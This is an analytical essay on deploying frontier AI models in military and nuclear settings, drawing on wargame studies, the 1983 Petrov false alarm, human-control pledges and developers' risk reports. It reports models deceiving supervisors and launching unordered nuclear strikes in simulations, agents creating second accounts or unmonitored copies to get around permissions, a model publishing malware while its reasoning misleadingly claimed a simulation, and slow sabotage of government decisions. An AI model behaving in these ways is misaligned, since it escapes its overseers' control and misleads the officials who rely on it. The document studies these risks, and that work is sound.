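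The outcome also depended on which models were paired. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An armed force that tests its model alone or against a copy would not learn how the model behaves against an enemy's model.

Small tendencies can also compound over several exchanges. If each side answers the other's last move with one 10 percent stronger, the tenth answer is 2.6 times as strong as the first move (1.1¹⁰). If each answer is 10 percent weaker, the tenth is about a third as strong as the first move (0.9¹⁰). An officer who saw only one recommendation would hardly notice the difference. People can break such a chain by waiting or by telephoning the other side, but Payne's games had no human players.

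### Models compared with people

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and then with language models in their place. Much of the models' overall approach matched the experts'. But the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), covers more rounds and compares six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did at first, then diverged as the simulations went on. They justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so a commander should not take a calm explanation as proof that a person would have given the same advice.

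Payne's games have no human comparison group. People might also have used nuclear weapons freely under rules that rewarded escalation, so the 95 percent figure does not show that models are more dangerous than human leaders.

### How far the results carry over to real use

Results vary widely with study design. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis by picking one of five options. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of these answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, a Thunderforge contractor, but they do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions.

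Part of the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent exists because the figures measure different things. Payne counts whole games, which had two players and lasted about 16 turns, for a total of about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use (1 − 0.98³²). The rest of the gap presumably comes from Payne's rules and the momentum of a long conflict.

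Scoring also matters in the earlier games. Elbaum and Panter used Rivera and colleagues' scale, on which 30 peaceful steps cancel out one nuclear attack, so a country could launch a nuclear attack and still have a low total score. They avoided this problem by also counting nuclear attacks separately.

Models also often give different answers to the same question, so an officer who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer is typical. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

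Changes of wording that should not matter can greatly affect how often a model launches a nuclear strike in a simulation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. In a version where the country was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in every language.

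Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore overstate how often those models would recommend a launch to an officer who asked directly. But a model that refuses less, which the Pentagon has sought, might answer the direct question too.

Models may also recognise that they are in a game. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war to change another government's policy. The average answer was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and all 20 models gave lower answers. Evaluation awareness could therefore make models escalate less in games than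 they would in a real crisis. It could also make them escalate more, because a model that recognises a game has less reason to hold back when no real person can die.

No published wargame appears to have used the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The models in Payne's games are a year or more old, and their successors may behave quite differently. Chupilkin's experiment included fairly recent models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but it was a questionnaire with no opponent.

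None of these games had a staff or commander review the model's choice before it took effect. In a real headquarters, officers compare the model's option with others, and lawyers, allies or political leaders can reject it, though automation bias weakens these checks. The games therefore give some evidence about the failure rate *f*, but none about *s*, the share of failures that get past review.

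An aggressive move in a game that rewards aggression is also not misalignment, because the model is pursuing the game's objective. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment closer to misalignment, in which Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in simulated settings. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, or disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this behavior.

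Better evidence would come from exercises that randomly assign a model to some staffs and not others, then compare the human commanders' decisions. Staffs with a model should use the deployed system, with its real instructions, documents and tools, because Jensen and colleagues expect these to change a model's behaviour. But if 10 percent of staffs ordered a strike without a model and 20 percent did so with one, an experiment would need about 200 staffs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and few armed forces could spare that many.

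Armed forces could more easily record what their models recommend in ordinary exercises and what commanders then do. Researchers can also compare models' moves with decisions in real crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does this for a simulated dispute over Greenland, using records of territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015.

### The false alarm of September 1983

The history of nuclear alarms is a better guide to false warnings than the games, which test advice far more. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people three weeks earlier. A siren sounded, and the computer reported that the United States had launched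 a missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable.

Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. In 1999 he explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of The Washington Post. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, which the military had rushed into service. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to detect missiles coming over the horizon. He reported a false alarm, and later admitted that this was partly a guess.

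Investigators found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of missile launches. Other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

A numerical example illustrates Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the new system gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Suppose also that 1 real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, while most false alarms would look that small. The chance that Petrov's five-missile alarm was real would then fall to roughly 1 in 10,000.

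A frontier model could do this calculation in seconds and without panic. It could also add facts Petrov did not have, such as the angle of the sun over the American missile fields. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

But the calculation needs a false-alarm rate, which nobody knows for a new system. Petrov drew on his knowledge of the system's flaws, whereas a model might accept the computer's rating of its own reliability. A model could also merge the satellite and radar data into a single estimate, such as a 90 percent chance of attack, and the officer would not see that the radars showed nothing.

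Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, similarly warned that using AI to combine different sources "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders rely on (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, 2026).

The effect of a model would therefore depend on how the officer used it. If Petrov had been able to see each sensor separately and ask a model for reasons to doubt the alarm, the model would probably have strengthened his doubt. Seeing only the model's conclusion could have removed that doubt.

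### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

| State | Recent statement | Does it mention the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions, in all cases (May 2026) | Yes |
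| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, with the United States) | Yes |
| Russia | Human judgment plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) | No |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) | No |
| India | Nuclear decisions remain under human control (February 2026) | No |
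| Pakistan | Supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | No |
| Israel and North Korea | No comparable statement | No |

These statements rule out a model that launches missiles by itself. However, the states have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found the same lack of shared definitions.

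Some states may not keep their promise, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, even that system left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

The larger gap is in the safeguards on what happens before a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French promises to keep a human in the loop extend to "informing" that decision, which could include early warning. But an officer who reads a model's summary aloud to the president also counts as a human in the loop. The principle that the US Congress wrote into law in the defence act for 2025 is narrower and requires human action only in carrying out the president's decisions.

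War plans are another gap. In a crisis, an American president would choose from options that planners had prepared long before. If a model had helped select the targets or draft the options, it would have influenced the president's choice even if it was not used during the crisis.

The promises also don't apply to conventional forces, where a nuclear crisis is most likely to begin, so none of them covers a model that recommends sinking a ship. The boundary between conventional and nuclear systems is also becoming less clear. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all its forces includes nuclear command and communications. A model that assesses enemy ships for a regional headquarters could then affect what nuclear commanders see.

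The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review the safety of its nuclear systems with AI in mind. Early warning would be a good place to start. The United States already looks for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar, before it treats a warning as real. A review could add a rule that no model may merge data from the two before an officer has seen each separately.

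## Whether military deployment raises catastrophic risk overall

A military model can contribute to a catastrophe most quickly during a crisis. It can also do so more slowly, by skewing the advice a government receives over many months or by gaining lasting access to systems that people think they control.

### Advice that leans one way

Suppose a model picks 100 reports a month about a rival's navy for a defence minister to read. Half of the incoming reports are alarming and half are reassuring, but the model picks 55 alarming and 45 reassuring ones. Every report is genuine. If each alarming report raises the odds the minister gives to an attack by 5 percent, and each reassuring one lowers them by the same factor, the odds rise about 1.6 times in a month (1.05¹⁰) and about 350 times in a year. A minister who initially put the chance of an attack at 1 percent would then put it at 78 percent.

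Real ministers don't revise their views so mechanically, and they hear from diplomats, allies and newspapers too. But a model could badly mislead a reader in this way without writing anything false or planning to mislead. If its training rewarded it for picking reports that officials opened, it might have learned that officials open alarming ones.

An agency could detect the bias toward alarming reports if it kept all the incoming reports and had someone classify them. One month of reports would not be enough, because a fair selection would include 55 or more alarming ones about 18 percent of the time. Over a year, a fair selection would be this skewed only about once in 3,000 times.

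People skew advice too. In 2005 a commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman examined why American intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It found that headlines and repetition in the president's daily briefings had made very few sources look like many confirming reports. A model that traced each claim to its source might have revealed how few there were, but one trained to imitate those briefings would probably have repeated the distortion.

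### Access that outlasts the task

Suppose an AI agent on a supply network loses its permissions every night at midnight, so it creates a second account to finish its overnight jobs. Months later, administrators withdraw the agent's permissions after a fault, but the agent can still use the second account, and so can a spy who finds it.

Anthropic has studied the risk that a model on its own systems starts a copy of itself that runs unmonitored, with weaker safeguards, for more than a few days. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 probably had no inclination to do this and rated that as moderate protection. In April, it rated the same protection as weak for Claude Mythos Preview, because that model might start a copy just to get around a permission or a usage limit. Anthropic had no evidence that Mythos Preview would then use the copy to do harm.

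Anthropic also relies on the scarcity of AI chips, since many of its staff would notice unauthorized use. A military network might have far fewer people who would notice. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo its work. When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, any software Claude had written there stayed in place unless someone replaced it.

### Decision sabotage within major governments

Anthropic (2025) listed "decision sabotage within major governments" among the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In the scenario described in its February 2026 risk report, a government lets a model shape much of the information that reaches important officials. The model has an aim of its own, such as gaining wider access, and over many interactions it favours that aim in what it shows officials and their advisers, subtly enough not to raise concern.

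Anthropic thinks most of the risk comes from the use of its models inside AI companies, and that governments account for a large majority of the rest.

| Protection | Anthropic's rating | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent inclination to sabotage decisions | Strong | Audits found no such goals, and this sabotage would take frequent action in many settings |
| Governments restrict what the model can do | Moderate | Governments adopt technology cautiously, and AI models don't have a reputation for high reliability |
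| Someone would notice | Weak | Anthropic can monitor little of this use, but operators might spot odd advice or revealing reasoning |

Anthropic considers the first protection largely sufficient on its own. This view is reasonable for slow sabotage, because a model that slants thousands of summaries would probably slant some during an audit. It is weaker for a crisis, when one false assessment of a submarine patrol might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The protection also depends on audits that a model may recognise as tests. Anthropic adds that an adversary could have planted a hidden behaviour, and that this is harder to test for realistically because the company has a limited view of government use. It has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one is unlikely.

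The second protection, cautious adoption, was already doubtful for the Pentagon when Anthropic published the report, because Hegseth's January strategy called for new models to be in service within 30 days of their release.

The third protection has weakened since February, because it partly relies on a model's reasoning to reveal bad intentions. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a security test, it repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the test environment that the internet was real, and says the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. An official who read only the reasoning could have taken the episode for an honest misunderstanding.

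### How heavily governments rely on models

The February report lists conditions that must hold for its conclusions to apply to later models. One is that no major government relies heavily on Claude in a way that would let it "heavily influence high-stakes decisions". Anthropic would doubt that this condition holds if it gained credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies in this way on any system built on a language model. Such reliance on ChatGPT or Grok would therefore count if the government also used Claude.

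Claude reportedly helped to rank targets through Maven in the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February. But nobody has published how often officers changed the ranking, or how many targets planners had chosen beforehand. There is also no public evidence that a model heavily influenced the decision to go to war.

The campaign therefore nearly voided the condition for targeting, and gave Anthropic good reason to look again. This doesn't mean that any sabotage took place. If the condition fails, Anthropic's argument needs new evidence before anyone can apply it to later models.

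The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude, which removes most of the risk from that model. The condition could still matter if the National Security Agency is using Mythos, as reported, because Claude would then still be deployed in the American government. Anthropic's April risk assessment of Mythos Preview would be little help, since it describes only pathways involving use within Anthropic.

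Another condition fails if a new model enters a setting where one of these dangers clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see how it behaves. Anthropic doesn't specify whose staff count. If only its own do, the condition would have failed as soon as any new Claude model entered the Pentagon's classified networks, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models there. If government and contractor staff count, the condition is easy to meet, but Anthropic would need the government to tell it how many of them can see how the model behaves.

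### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments still pointed to a very low risk but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

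The new rating covers eight routes to catastrophe together, including the undermining of government decisions. The incidents that led to it happened in security tests, so the change is weak evidence about advice to officials. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from use outside the company is unlikely compared with internal use and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It says most reversible harm from internal use is "likely" to be mitigated. It argues that customers use its models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do. This may be true of a typical ministry, but much less so of a military command that has built its targeting around a model.

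The rating also leaves out honest mistakes. Anthropic's February description of the threat included a model making "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but thezvi points out that the August version does not. The assessment would therefore not cover a model that ranked a school as a target because of old data. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it overlooked break-ins during its own tests until it went back and searched the records. That doubt is stronger for a classified network, where the company has no records to search.

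METR has become slightly less confident in Anthropic's argument that the route through governments contributes little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the argument and raised no significant objection. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, only "mostly" agreed. It objected that the argument relies on an alignment assessment too insensitive to give strong assurance.

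METR accepted that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders have no such experience with a version that exists only on a classified network.

Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's reviews, but METR has still published harsh conclusions. It found, for example, that another section of the February report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Such a review can test Anthropic's reasoning but can't establish what governments do with Claude.

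### What other developers assess

Anthropic's rivals say less about this danger in their safety frameworks, which set out the risks developers test for and how they respond. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It lists models undermining their own safeguards as an area for further research. Any testing in these areas would benefit a classified deployment, but the framework doesn't assess what happens if a government comes to depend on the model.

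Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers models that could manipulate people's beliefs in high-stakes settings, though it treats them mainly as tools for malicious users. It also covers models that reason well enough to undermine human control. Neither part deals separately with government or military use.

xAI's framework of August 2025 addresses loss of control partly through MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It accepts a model that is dishonest in less than half of the test's cases. The test is designed to provoke lying, so this doesn't mean that Grok lies half the time in ordinary use. But it is a loose limit for a model that might brief a general.

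All three versions are more than a year old, and a company can assess a deployment without describing it in its framework. Independent work has the same gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not from agents used by their government customers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the framework behind its risk reports, says that sabotage by AI systems in government may become a concern "down the line". The policy took effect in July, after the Iran campaign had begun.

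### Risk added and risk removed

These assessments concern the risk that a model adds. Claim 6 also requires an estimate of the risk it removes. Let *R* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if an armed force uses no frontier models. If deployment adds *a* to that chance and removes *r*, the new chance is *R* + *a* − *r*. Deployment raises the overall risk only if

*a* > *r*.

Most of the evidence for claims 1 to 5 concerns *a*. Fewer human errors in a nuclear alarm, stronger cyber defences and better deterrence all count towards *r*. Fewer mistaken strikes would save lives, but they count towards *r* only if they also make a catastrophe less likely. A model that prevented a strike like the one at Minab would save more than a hundred people but hardly change the chance of a great-power war. An armed force could therefore have a good humanitarian reason to use a model that slightly increases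 catastrophic risk.

Whether deployment raises overall risk also depends on the alternatives, because few armed forces are choosing only between no AI and unrestricted agents. The following figures are invented and give annual chances per 100,000.

| Arrangement | Risk added (*a*) | Risk removed (*r*) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice only | 2 | 5 | −3 |
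| Agents with narrow authority | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| The same agents from a less careful supplier | 12 | 8 | +4 |

On these figures, agents with narrow authority are the safest choice. If they added 6 instead of 4, advice alone would be safer. If skewed advice raised the risk of advice alone from 2 to 6, using no models would be safer than relying on their advice. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people with different guesses can reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

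A ban on frontier models would not stop all use. One defence official has already described working with Claude at home because the government's tools were slower. Staff who did the same with sensitive work could expose it on a commercial service.

A model limited to giving advice cannot delete files or fire weapons, but it can still skew intelligence and make bad recommendations in a crisis.

Narrow authority suits tasks where speed matters and people can reverse a mistake, such as a temporary firewall block. It is poorly suited to disabling an enemy's power grid. In the table, moving from advice to narrow agents adds 2 to the risk and removes 3, so the extra authority is worth having. A commander could make the same comparison for each new permission instead of approving "agents" as a whole.

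A less careful supplier might offer the same abilities with weaker testing. This raises *a* without necessarily reducing *r*, so a buyer who compares only speed and convenience would not notice the difference.

### The case that delay is more dangerous

The Pentagon's strongest argument for deploying AI is that rivals will use military AI whatever the United States does. An armed force that waits could then lose a war it might have deterred, or suffer a cyber attack too fast for people to stop. It would also have less experience with the technology when it needed it. On this argument, waiting would keep catastrophic risk high by forgoing the reduction that deployment could bring.

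The premise about rivals is plausible, given the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek's models, and the need for speed is real in network defence.

There is much less evidence that a short delay would be dangerous. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models that a senior official had called "just behind", and Palantir's technology chief says the change did not hinder operations. If he is right, the Pentagon can tolerate being a few months behind the best available model, but this doesn't show that it could do without frontier models for years.

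Delay can also reduce *a*. In the table, narrow agents lower the yearly risk by 4, so waiting two months gives up about 0.7 of that reduction. If two months of testing cut the added risk from 4 to 3, the armed force would gain about 0.8 over the remaining ten months. The delay would then be slightly better than deploying immediately, even though the figures favour deployment. If testing found nothing, the delay would be a net loss because the armed force would give up the 0.7 without reducing the added risk.

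The department has not made this comparison in public. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief dismissed a widely shared warning from an Anthropic researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). He may be right that the warning was exaggerated, but the choice between testing for two months and deploying at once depends on risks much smaller than those in the most alarming forecasts.

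### Danzig and the loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made the opposing case in *Technology Roulette* (2018), before frontier models existed. He accepts that the American military has strong reasons to seek technological superiority, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. As many armed forces race to adopt complex and opaque technologies, he expects them to lose control of some of what they build through accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage. He doesn't think a human in the loop is enough to prevent this, partly because that person depends on information from machines.

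Armed forces have lost control of new weapons before. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, and hit Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. NotPetya did not use AI. An offensive AI agent could choose its next target more carefully, but it could also find routes that its operators had not considered.

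Secrecy can make military accidents worse. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

A race to deploy military AI models can raise the total risk even when each side has a good reason to join. Suppose one side's deployment adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, but removes 1 by preventing that side's own mistakes and 5 by deterring its rival. If only one side deploys, the risk falls by 2 points. If both deploy and the deterrent effects cancel out, each adds a net 3 points, so the risk rises by 6. Either side could still fear being the only one without the models.

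The weak premise in Danzig's argument is that rival countries' gains cancel out. They might cancel out for systems that help each side strike first, but better cyber defences may make both countries safer by making each harder to attack. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a program like ECHOTRIBBLE than to agents that search a country's own network for intruders.

How often a loss of control becomes a catastrophe is also uncertain. NotPetya and Sverdlovsk were serious, but neither caused mass death on the scale of a great-power war. Nuclear forces have had many accidents and false alarms since 1945 without an accidental nuclear explosion. That record is due partly to luck and partly to decades of work on safety devices. Frontier models have not had decades of such work, and they have no settled design for engineers to improve.

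Danzig wants armed forces to give accident risk more priority and to plan for accidents with rivals as well as allies, since an escaped virus or a faulty AI system can harm every side. This cooperation would reduce *a* for both countries without requiring either to trust the other's intentions. He doesn't conclude that the United States should stop alone.

### If a careful developer withdraws

In its scaling policy, Anthropic argues more generally that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence over safety. Applied to a military contract, this argument implies that refusing only hands the work to a less careful developer.

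Let *c* be the net change in risk from deploying the careful developer's model, *l* the net change from deploying a less careful developer's model, and *q* the chance that the less careful developer steps in if the careful one withdraws. If the armed force would otherwise have no model, withdrawing is riskier than staying when *ql* > *c*. For example, if *c* is +2 and *l* is +4, both models raise the risk, and withdrawing is worse only if the chance of replacement is above one half. If the careful developer's model lowers the risk, withdrawing is worse even if nobody replaces it.

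The events of 2026 support the premise that other developers will step in. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though it didn't withdraw, and by 1 May the department had announced agreements with eight companies. For the American military, *q* is close to 1 as long as several capable developers want the work.

The premise that Anthropic's replacements are less careful is harder to judge. xAI's limit on dishonesty is loose, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. OpenAI also says it has engineers with security clearances on site and safety checks that it can update, which Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's departure may therefore have improved monitoring of the models on classified networks, even if Claude was better aligned.

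Staying in military work protects people only if it gives the developer some influence. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits on the military's use of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk when it held to them. Anthropic still had some influence through Claude's training, which the Pentagon could not easily reverse.

Another weakness of the argument is that every developer can use it. If each believes its rivals are worse, all of them will accept terms that none would have chosen alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the related worry that other companies may use the changes in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

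A developer that insists on independent tests can lose military work to one that does not. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by promising to follow its stricter safety recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It would be hard to be confident of this for military contracts while most of their terms are secret. The Pentagon could solve the problem more easily than any of its suppliers because it buys from all of them. It could require the same independent tests for every model before allowing it onto a classified network, so that developers would not lose work by insisting on them.
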